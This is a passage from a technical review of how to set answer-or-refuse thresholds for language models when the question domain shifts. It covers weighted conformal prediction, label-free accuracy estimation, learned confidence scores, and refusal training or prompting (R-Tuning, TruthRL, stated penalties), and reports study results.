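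Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of aircraft wing noise. They predicted a range for each measurement and wanted 90% of the ranges to contain the true value. When they resampled the test data to make some conditions more common, only 82.2% of the ranges from ordinary conformal prediction did. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the correct weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. The experiment had only five input variables, and the resampling guaranteed that the method's main assumption held.

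That assumption is covariate shift, which requires that the probability of answering a given question correctly stays the same. The weights in the example depend only on the subject, so if the new medical questions are harder than the old ones, the weight of 4 increases the influence of old results that no longer apply. The method also has no examples to reweight if the new domain contains a kind of question that the validation set lacks.

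*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that weighting can also correct for label shift. The weights then depend on whether each answer was right. If base accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, each right answer in the validation set gets a weight of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 and each wrong one gets 0.8/0.4 = 2. A threshold that let through 48 right and 8 wrong answers per 100 validation questions should then let through 16 of each per 100 questions in the new domain. To choose the weights, a developer has to know which kind of shift has occurred.

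### Large weights and small samples

A few heavily weighted questions can dominate the estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common approximation for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each question's weight. In the example, the 450 answers shown at a threshold of 0.9 provide only about as much information as 109 equally weighted ones. In the wing-noise experiment, the weighted results varied about as much as unweighted results from a sample of that experiment's effective size.

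Some guarantees depend on the largest weight, which can make them much weaker. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 for one rare group and about 0.99 for everything else. The two domains are nearly identical, yet any bound that scales with the largest weight is as weak as if the validation set were 21 times smaller.

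A developer may also want to guarantee a minimum coverage. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how much data it takes to certify both an error limit and a minimum coverage in a new domain. Their method uses labelled questions from the old domain to certify the error limit and unlabelled questions from the new one to certify the coverage. They prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no method can reliably certify both in every case, however much data there is.

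In a simulation with 1,024 combinations of settings, Liu and colleagues' method issued a certificate in 583 when it had the exact weights, but in only eight when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was false. Weighted conformal prediction, which isn't designed to guarantee both limits together, significantly violated them in 40 combinations, and a method that treated its estimates as exact significantly violated them in 662. Liu and colleagues then tried to certify a transfer from SQuAD to NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, but their method did not certify any threshold. Their later analysis suggests that no threshold could have met the error limit with the required coverage.

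### Estimating the weights for text

Developers rarely know the density ratio, but they can estimate it by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of questions from the old and new domains and gives a question an 80% probability of being from the new one, that question's estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Training the classifier requires only the questions, not their answers.

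With text, the classifier can separate the two domains too well. It could probably tell TriviaQA questions from patients' notes almost perfectly, and nearly every validation question would then get a weight close to zero. If a new question had a weight of 200 and the validation set had a total weight of 1,000, the left side of the conformal condition would be 200/1,200, or about 17%, even if the model had made no mistakes on the validation set. The system would have to refuse the question under a 10% limit.

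Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to estimate the ratio from raw prompts, so they first convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning, and train the classifier on the embeddings. They also replace the new question's weight with a fixed value, by default the largest weight in the validation set, so that one unusual question can't dominate the calculation. They report that, on MMLU, their prediction sets contained the right answer more reliably than those from ordinary conformal prediction, especially when the domains were very different. Like Saeed and colleagues' tests of prediction sets, this result doesn't show how often a system that must answer or refuse would be wrong.

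An even simpler approach is to estimate the weights from a few summary numbers. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) does this for long medical answers, using prompt length, response length, and statistics from SelfCheck, a score meant to detect false statements. The calibration set contained more of the easy questions and the test set contained more of the hard ones, and weighting brought the results closer to the target. But the researchers had used a SelfCheck score to decide which questions were easy, so the classifier that estimated the weights was given almost exactly the information that distinguished the two sets. Two real datasets may differ in ways these numbers don't capture.

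There is little evidence about refusal thresholds themselves. When Salem and colleagues weighted MMLU-Pro questions to resemble ARC-Challenge, Llama's coverage rose by nine points, but they didn't report its error rate.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer may first want to know how much harder the new questions are. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates this with a method called Average Thresholded Confidence. The method sets a threshold so that the share of validation answers scoring above it equals the model's accuracy on the validation set. If the model gets 60% of the validation questions right, the threshold is the score that 60% of its answers exceed. If only 35% of its answers in the new domain exceed that score, the estimated base accuracy there is 35%.

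A developer can use the accuracy estimate as a warning that the domain has become harder and, under label shift, as the base accuracy needed for the weights. This threshold isn't meant for deciding which answers to show.

Garg and colleagues tested the method mostly on image classifiers. On new versions of ImageNet, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 points for averaging the model's confidence. They also tested the method on text classification with DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. There, its estimates were off by an average of 1.6 points for product reviews and 7.1 for online comments.

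Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough check of Garg's method on a larger language model. On TriviaQA, 35.5% of Llama2-Chat-7B's answers passed their Min-Prob threshold, and base accuracy was 45.2%. The corresponding figures were 12.7% and 16.6% on Natural Questions, and 20.9% and 21.7% on PopQA. The share of answers that passed fell roughly in line with accuracy. Garg's method would have used a somewhat lower threshold, so its accuracy estimates would have been at least 12.7% for Natural Questions and 20.9% for PopQA. The 13B model's threshold was too lenient for a similar check.

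The estimate is least reliable when the new domain contains unfamiliar kinds of examples. In four tests where the image classes were the same but contained new subtypes, such as unfamiliar animal breeds, the average errors ranged from 7 to 18 points, compared with 4 to 10 for familiar subtypes. The method will probably also overestimate accuracy on questions about popular misconceptions, because the model gives high scores to wrong answers. Garg and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can work for every change of domain.

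A good estimate of accuracy doesn't show that the refusal threshold works. In the earlier example of long titles and common misconceptions, half the answers scored above 0.7. With 0.7 as its threshold, the method would estimate an accuracy of 50%, not far from the true 60%. Yet using 0.7 as the refusal threshold led to the wrong decision on 70% of the questions.

### Predicting a threshold from 20 questions

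Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, train a second model to predict how reliable the first model's scores will be in a new domain. The second model takes 20 unlabelled questions from that domain and outputs a precision curve, which gives the predicted accuracy on answered questions at each threshold.

To train it, they need labelled questions from many other domains:

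1. They mix randomly chosen domains in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history.
2. They use the labels to calculate the first model's true precision curve on that mixture.
3. They give the second model 20 questions from the mixture, without answers, and train it to predict the curve at ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.
4. They repeat this for 20,000 mixtures.

The developer can then read a threshold off the predicted curve. If predicted accuracy is 84% at a threshold of 0.6 and 92% at 0.7, a straight line between the two points reaches 90% at 0.675. The first model's answers and scores don't change.

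Li and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM2-Large and Meta's LLaMA-65B, both from 2023, with a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B as the second model. They used MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and XNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, across ten genres and 15 languages. The table shows results for an accuracy target of 90%. Each cell gives the percentage of test mixtures on which the threshold met the target, followed by recall, which normally means the same as K_aware.

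| Source of the threshold | PaLM2, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU | PaLM2, XNLI | PaLM2, XNLI, unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One curve for all the training data | 64 / 88 | 59 / 51 | 55 / 71 | 63 / 70 |
| Average of the domains' curves | 78 / 84 | 80 / 41 | 55 / 71 | 63 / 70 |
| 20 labelled questions from the mixture | 47 / 86 | 40 / 48 | 38 / 68 | 43 / 69 |
| Curve predicted from 20 unlabelled questions | 85 / 80 | 89 / 39 | 75 / 66 | 74 / 67 |
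| True curve | 100 / 85 | 100 / 51 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 72 |

The first row shows that a change of subject alone can make a threshold miss its target. All MMLU questions have the same format, yet PaLM2's overall threshold missed the target on more than a third of the mixtures. The third row confirms that 20 labels are too few to meet an accuracy target reliably.

Predicting the curve had the highest success rate in every column, but much of that gain comes from aiming a little above the target accuracy. This raises the success rate considerably because an accuracy of 89% counts as a failure here, just as 60% does. Li and colleagues train the second model to aim high by penalising overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates. For PaLM2 on MMLU, the success rate was 64% with the single overall curve, 68% with a predicted curve trained with equal penalties, and 85% with the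 heavier penalty.

The average penalty per question is a fairer test than the success rate because it also counts too much caution against the model. Li and colleagues set the penalty at 1 for a wrong answer and at 0.4 or 0.6 for a refusal, equivalent to L = 1.5 or about 0.67. For PaLM2 on MMLU with the lower refusal penalty, the average was 0.169 with the overall curve, 0.157 with the predicted curve and 0.150 with the true one. Across the two models, two datasets and two refusal penalties, predicting the curve closed between about a sixth and just under two-thirds of the gap between the overall threshold and the ideal one. The second model had therefore learned something about the domains, though less than the success rates suggest.

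The method did worse with LLaMA-30B. For a target accuracy of 95%, the predicted curve succeeded on 52% of MMLU mixtures. The average of the domains' curves succeeded on 94%, but its recall was only 9%. Li and colleagues think the second model had too few examples to learn from, because LLaMA-30B rarely reached 95% accuracy at any threshold.

The "unseen" XNLI domains are also not very new, because each is a genre in one language and the training data probably included the same genre in other languages. All the questions were multiple-choice, and Li and colleagues leave testing on instruction-tuned models to future work. Moving from trivia to contracts would be a much harder test of the method than these were.

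### Training a score on a third dataset

Kamath and colleagues assumed in 2020 that the developer has no data from the new domain, labelled or unlabelled, but has some labelled data from another domain the model wasn't trained on. They trained BERT to answer questions from SQuAD and used five other datasets: NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. In each experiment, one of the five supplied the labelled data available in advance and another supplied the new questions. They tested on 4,000 questions from SQuAD and 4,000 from the new dataset, and averaged the results over all 20 such pairs.

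A score of 0.6 meant about 80% accuracy on SQuAD but only 45% on the other datasets, so a threshold that suited SQuAD let through too many wrong answers elsewhere. BERT was underconfident on SQuAD partly because the test data accepts several answers to a question, while the training data gives only one. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer per question in the test, BERT was well calibrated on SQuAD but still overconfident on the other datasets.

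They replaced the probability with the output of a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest predicts whether BERT's answer is correct from seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from the third dataset, and used another 400 from each to adjust its settings. The table shows the coverage each score allows at two levels of accuracy.

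| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| BERT's probability, with BERT also trained on the third dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Random forest trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Random forest trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, the forest gained 7.9 percentage points of coverage over the raw probability, but about 70% of that gain needed no data from outside SQuAD. Kamath and colleagues also tested a method that needed no extra training. They ran BERT 30 times on each question with random parts of the network switched off and averaged the probabilities of its answer, which gave 57.5% coverage. Adding this information to the forest raised coverage to 60.0%, but answering each question took 30 times as much computation.

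These figures compare scores and don't test a threshold chosen in advance. For each score, the researchers used the labelled test questions to find the coverage at exactly 80% accuracy. A developer without those labels could instead choose the threshold that gives the most coverage with at least 80% accuracy on SQuAD. BERT got 81% of SQuAD questions right without refusing any, so with that threshold it would answer every question, and its accuracy on the mixture would be about 60%.

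The forest helped mainly by making scores comparable between the two kinds of question. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from the new dataset, its advantage over the raw probability almost disappeared. Passage length, which varies greatly between the datasets, was one of its most useful features, and coverage fell from 56.1% to 51.7% without it. A chatbot that answers without a passage would need another way to tell the kinds of question apart. A fixed threshold may also work better with the forest's scores when every question comes from a new domain, since they were better calibrated than BERT's outside SQuAD, but Kamath and colleagues didn't test this.

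The choice of third dataset mattered too. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, helped each other the most. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. If the developer could get labelled questions from the new dataset itself, training BERT on them and using its raw probability worked better than training the forest.

Some of the remaining errors came from grading. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 TriviaQA answers that were marked wrong but had received high scores from a random forest trained with NewsQA. Of these, 62 were valid alternatives to the reference answer or differed from it only slightly. On HotpotQA, the figure was 34 out of 100.

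### Predicting correctness from a model's internal state

Newer learned scores often use the language model's internal state, which contains much more information than a few probabilities. *Knowing When to Quit* found that such a score could still rank answers well when the domain changed between school and competition mathematics. Saeed and colleagues tested a learned score that is more like the random forest. With the smaller of their two models, it exceeded its error limit a third as often as the raw probability did.

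In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly, using the model's internal state just before it writes the first token. Kazei then moved the probes, without retraining, between TriviaQA, PopQA and ConfabQA, a set of 784 factual questions he created. Llama's probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, but the advantage collapsed for Qwen and Gemma. At 81%, a probe that was right 75% of the time on its original dataset, where guessing gives 50%, would be right about 70% of the time on a new one.

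This is closer to a test of threshold transfer than Kamath's experiment was, because the probe's cut-off between "will be right" and "won't be right" also stayed the same. But the cut-off was not chosen to meet an error limit, and the same Qwen model graded all the answers, including Llama's.

Kazei also checked how much of a probe's success comes from the question alone. A classifier can do well by learning that questions about obscure films or recent years are hard, without using anything specific to the model's knowledge, and those patterns may not hold in another domain. On balanced samples of PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's probe scored 21 to 25 points higher than classifiers that used only features of the question. Qwen's margins were much smaller, and on ConfabQA its margin was at most about 3 points, which could be chance.

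Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since moving to Qwen3-4B changed the margin by less than 2 points. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers had trained it to refuse questions it answered confidently and wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such training. He didn't test whether this training caused the difference.

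## Training or instructing the model to refuse

Developers can train a model to refuse in its own words, or tell it in the prompt when to refuse, instead of applying a threshold to its answers. Neither approach reliably solves the transfer problem. When the subject changed, models trained with R-Tuning, an early method, refused far more of the questions they could answer. In two studies from October 2026, models trained to refuse had no clear advantage over a threshold on a good confidence score. Some models follow a threshold stated in the prompt, but only loosely. Ten models hardly reacted when the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 points to 100.

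### The case for dropping the threshold

Chen and colleagues argue that thresholds transfer poorly to new domains, so the model should learn to express the limits of its knowledge. This helps only if learned refusal transfers better than a threshold does, and their experiments gave mixed evidence on whether it does.

The argument also holds only if training removes the threshold and developers couldn't get the same benefit by keeping it and improving the answers or the confidence score.

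### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, blame ordinary fine-tuning for teaching models to guess when they don't know the answer. Their method works as follows:

1. The original model answers every training question once. A question counts as known if the answer matches the reference answer, and as unknown otherwise.
2. The researchers write out each question with its reference answer, followed by a second question asking whether the model is sure it answered accurately from its own knowledge. The text ends with "I am sure" for known questions and "I am unsure" for unknown ones.
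3. They fine-tune the model on these texts.
4. In use, the model answers a new question, receives the second question and completes the sentence "I am".

The training texts contain the correct answer even for unknown questions, so the model learns to write "I am unsure" after correct answers. A variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces those answers with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is not known", so the model refuses outright.

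Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on new subjects within the same dataset, so the question format stayed the same. They trained on 15 of the 31 domains in ParaRel, a dataset of short questions about facts such as a person's birthplace or native language, and tested on the other 16. They split MMLU's 57 subjects the same way.

The table shows R-Tuning-R's results, first for familiar domains and then for new ones. K_aware and U_aware, calculated from the published figures, sort questions by whether the original model answered them correctly.

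| Model and dataset | Answered | Accuracy on answered questions | K_aware | U_aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B, ParaRel | 44.7% / 40.8% | 82.8% / 44.0% | 88% / 63% | 80% / 69% |
| LLaMA-7B, ParaRel | 44.1% / 28.1% | 86.0% / 69.5% | 84% / 51% | 80% / 84% |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel | 44.0% / 30.2% | 87.1% / 76.1% | 83% / 60% | 84% / 86% |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | 42.5% / 48.3% | 57.5% / 67.3% | 57% / 63% | 68% / 65% |

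On ParaRel, K_aware fell by 23 to 33 points. Llama2-Chat-7B lost 28 points with its Min-Prob threshold when going from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, so learned refusal can become too strict in much the same way as a threshold. Lower base accuracy can't explain the fall in either case. On MMLU, the 13B model transferred without a loss, but it was also much worse at telling known from unknown questions to begin with. The two smaller models answered no more than 13% of the MMLU questions in either set.

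The main version of R-Tuning gives a confidence score as well as a decision, so the researchers could measure how well it ranks answers by confidence. They used average precision, which averages the accuracy on answered questions over all thresholds and is higher when correct answers rank above wrong ones. In ParaRel's new domains, R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning for LLaMA-13B (77.3% to 64.1%) but lower for LLaMA-7B (74.6% to 78.1%).

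They also trained on five datasets together and tested on a sixth, HaluEval, where R-Tuning again ranked answers better than ordinary fine-tuning did. They conclude that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. But HaluEval supplies a passage with each question, as does HotpotQA, one of the five training datasets.

R-Tuning also made models refuse unanswerable questions. After R-Tuning, LLaMA-7B refused between 95% and 99% of the questions in three collections of unanswerable questions, such as questions about invented creatures or why mice can catch cats. The original model refused at most 17%. All of these questions should be refused, so a model that says "I am unsure" whenever a question looks odd would also do well. Ruling this out would have required answerable questions that look equally odd.

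### The threshold inside the training

When a model is trained to refuse, the threshold is often applied earlier, in choosing the training examples. Chen and colleagues train the model to refuse the 10% of questions with the lowest scores and to answer the 20% with the highest. In another variant, R-Tuning-U, the original model answers each training question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most disagreement among their answers become the "unsure" examples.

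That 50% cut-off doesn't depend on how much the model knows. The original LLaMA-7B correctly answered 27% of the MMLU test questions in the familiar subjects. If the training questions were about as hard, the model was trained to add "I am sure" after its answer to at least 23% of them, even though it had originally got them wrong. R-Tuning-U still ranked answers better than the standard method in eight of 12 comparisons, so a crude cut-off can be good enough for ranking. That result gives little evidence about whether the refusal rate suits a particular use.

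Even the standard version of R-Tuning, which labels questions by correctness, has an implicit threshold. Fine-tuning pushes the probability of "sure" towards the share of similar training questions that the model knew. If the model writes whichever of "sure" and "unsure" is more probable, it applies a threshold of about 0.5 to that probability. By the cost rule, this threshold is appropriate when a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good. The threshold also depends on the mix of known and unknown questions in the training data, so it can become unsuitable if base accuracy falls.

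Reinforcement learning sets the threshold through rewards. In this kind of training, the model produces several replies to a question, and the training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. TruthRL, a method from 2026, gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for a refusal, where r is normally 0. An answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering pays when

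p > (1 + r)/2.

A developer would set r to −0.5 for a threshold of 0.25, or to +0.5 for a threshold of 0.75. In practice, the reward gives very little control over how often the model refuses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained three models on three datasets with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards.

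They also tried more extreme rewards with one model. At r = −1, where a refusal is as bad as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 it should have refused only when it had less than a 5% chance of being right, but coverage dropped sharply, and further changes in the reward made little difference. A developer who trains a model this way gets roughly one refusal rate and can't easily choose another.

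### Better refusals or better answers

Training a model to refuse can also improve the answers it gives. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare methods at the same coverage and split the error rate among answered questions into parts:

error rate = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis.

Here c is coverage and r₀ is the original model's error rate when it never refuses. G_ans is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of refused questions that the original model had answered incorrectly.

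One of the scores they used for the external threshold was semantic entropy. The model answers a question ten more times, a program groups answers with the same meaning, and confidence is higher when most answers fall into one group. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, converted from the published figures into counts per 1,000 questions. Both systems answer 727 of the 1,000.

| | Threshold on semantic entropy | TruthRL |
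|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the original model | 398 | 398 |
| Removed by refusing | 237 | 235 |
| Removed by better answers | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong answers shown | 161 | 118 |
| Error rate among answered questions | 22.1% | 16.2% |

TruthRL gave 43 fewer wrong answers, entirely because it answered better. Averaged over the three models and three datasets, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL refused were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy. The figure was only 59.5% for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so refusal training looks much better when compared with a weak confidence score.

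The split is approximate because it classifies TruthRL's refusals using the original model's answers, and TruthRL has changed the model. The trained model may now be able to answer some of the refused questions that the original model got wrong, but the formula counts those refusals as successes.

If the advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train the model only to answer correctly and then add a threshold. Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). Their score comes from a probe fitted to the trained model's internal state using labelled training questions. The table compares average error rates, with coverage matched to each refusal-trained model. UCPO, another reinforcement-learning method, adjusts the value of refusing during training.

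| Refusal method | Its own error rate | Probe and threshold, original model | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, r = 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a confidence threshold applied to the model they started from. TruthRL was much more competitive. Across TruthRL's three rewards, TAPS had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. That average lead comes entirely from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL had the lower error rate, by an average of 0.3 points.

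These results weaken the case for refusal training, but they don't show that thresholds transfer. The researchers trained and tested each model on the same dataset, and they used the test questions to set the threshold that matched coverage. A developer would have to choose the threshold in advance.

TAPS also needs a new score after training. Accuracy training made Llama-3.1-8B's own confidence signals considerably worse at ranking its answers, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it to the trained model.

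### Refusal training and a learned selector on Natural Questions

Terven and colleagues did test on a new dataset. Besides using the self-grading score, they trained a selector, a small add-on to Qwen3-14B that predicts whether a candidate answer is correct, on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. They also used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to answer or write "IDK", in four versions with three runs each. The table averages results over the thresholds 0.65 and 0.85, and each cell gives the share of questions answered, the error rate among those answered and the payoff per question.

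| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% / 42.9% / −0.141 | 57.1% / 74.1% / −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% / 22.1% / +0.009 | 10.0% / 48.5% / −0.023 |
| Recalibrated self-grading score | 20.2% / 23.0% / +0.024 | 10.7% / 63.6% / −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% / 14.5% / +0.042 | 9.5% / 43.0% / −0.012 |

On Natural Questions, every method did worse than refusing everything. The selector and the best reinforcement-learning version answered about the same share of questions, but the selector made fewer errors. These results give no sign that refusal transfers better when the model learns it. The selector's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.648 for the self-grading score. The better score recovered some of the loss, but only 54% of the answers that passed the selector's 0.65 threshold were correct.

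This reinforcement learning test was small, with 504 questions per run compared with up to 10,000 in Zhang and colleagues (2026), and the differences between the four versions could all be due to chance. The training method also has a built-in weakness, because it compares each reply's reward with the average of the other replies to the same question. A higher threshold lowers the reward for right and wrong answers by the same amount, so if none of the replies is a refusal, the threshold cancels out and the model learns nothing about how bad errors are.

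The threshold in the prompt had little effect on the trained models. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 cut coverage on TriviaQA by 2.0 percentage points in the version whose rewards changed with the threshold, and by 2.2 points in a control version with fixed rewards.

### Stating a threshold in the prompt

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models can follow a stated threshold. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. They prompted the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 without printing the number, answer if the rating was above T%, and otherwise choose a fifth option that meant asking for help. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

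GPT-4o, a model from 2024, refused more often as T rose, and the answers it did give became more accurate. To see how closely it followed T, the researchers used confidence calculated from its token probabilities when it had no option to refuse. They fitted a curve to its decisions, which puts the stated threshold at which the model refuses half the time at roughly

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

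For an answer with 80% confidence, this gives 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have answered in every such case until T reached 80%. Rearranging the formula shows that a stated threshold of 50% had the effect of a threshold of about 82%, and even a stated threshold of 0% had the effect of a 54% threshold.

GPT-4o also doesn't apply the cut-off strictly. At 80% confidence, the fitted curve implies that it refused about 18% of the time when T was 0 and about 85% when T was 100. Some of the mismatch may come from measurement, because the confidence rating the model was supposed to make silently may differ from the researchers' figure.

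The relationship differed between models. The multiplier in the corresponding formulas was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek 671B and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B. With the original prompt, Gemma refused less than 5% of the questions until T reached 80. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma refuse every question at T = 100. A developer who did this would be tuning the prompt on test results, much as one tunes a threshold. All the questions came from one dataset, so we don't know whether a stated threshold of 50% would still have the effect of an 82% threshold on another.

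A model that refuses based on its confidence can still refuse the wrong questions. In an earlier part of the experiment, the prompt stated no threshold and warned that some questions might have no correct option. GPT-4o refused 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 in the calibration analysis. If that figure holds for the test questions, and the scores for correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width, an external threshold that refused the same share of questions would have given an accuracy of about 94%.

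### Stating a penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stated the penalty for an error instead. Their prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "ABSTAIN" and −λ for a wrong answer, with λ between 0.1 and 100. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on GSM8K and the harder GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult academic questions).

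Under the cost rule, a model facing a penalty of 100 should answer only when it is at least 99% confident. The models still answered almost everything, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the penalty-based rule outside the model, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer or refuse. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.537 to −0.087 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. These scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ. Wang and colleagues take the gains as evidence that models have useful confidence signals but don't act on them. However, all ten models still scored below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher. The results on GPQA Diamond support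 the claim better, since the external rule improved every model's score averaged over all penalties, and nine of the ten scored above zero.

Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a threshold and a procedure for using it, whereas Wang and colleagues left it to work out the threshold from the penalty. That extra step may explain the failure. The studies also used different models and questions, and Gemma's response to the paraphrases shows how much can depend on wording. Two failed prompts therefore don't prove that no prompt would work. *I-CALM* (2026) combines announced payoffs with a request for the model's confidence and instructions that favour truthful answers.

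If a developer already has the confidence and the penalty, applying the cost rule in code is simpler. The rule then changes exactly as intended when the penalty changes, although the confidence may still be badly calibrated in a new domain.

### Where a setting remains

Some methods train the model to refuse but let the developer adjust how often it does. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues train a model to begin each reply with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an answer. The developer can set a threshold on the refusal token's probability and adjust it to change the refusal rate without retraining. R-Tuning allows something similar, since the developer can also set a threshold on the probability of "sure".

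A developer can also add an external score to a model trained to refuse, but the score can only add refusals, not reverse them. Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to the questions TruthRL answered. The probe could remove more answers, and on Natural Questions and PopQA the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage. It couldn't recover the questions TruthRL had refused, because the model had produced no candidate answers for them.

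Changing the model's internal state can raise or lower its refusal rate. Kumaran and colleagues took the average difference between Gemma's internal states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions and added or subtracted it while the model ran. The refusal rate ranged from 66.5% to 7.0%, depending on the strength and direction of the change. Accuracy on answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% at the highest refusal rate to 53.7% at the lowest, so the extra refusals removed many right answers along with the wrong ones.

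A developer would normally use labelled questions to choose a value for each of these settings. The probability of a refusal token can shift between domains just as Min-Prob does, so a value that gives the right refusal rate on trivia may give the wrong one on medical questions.
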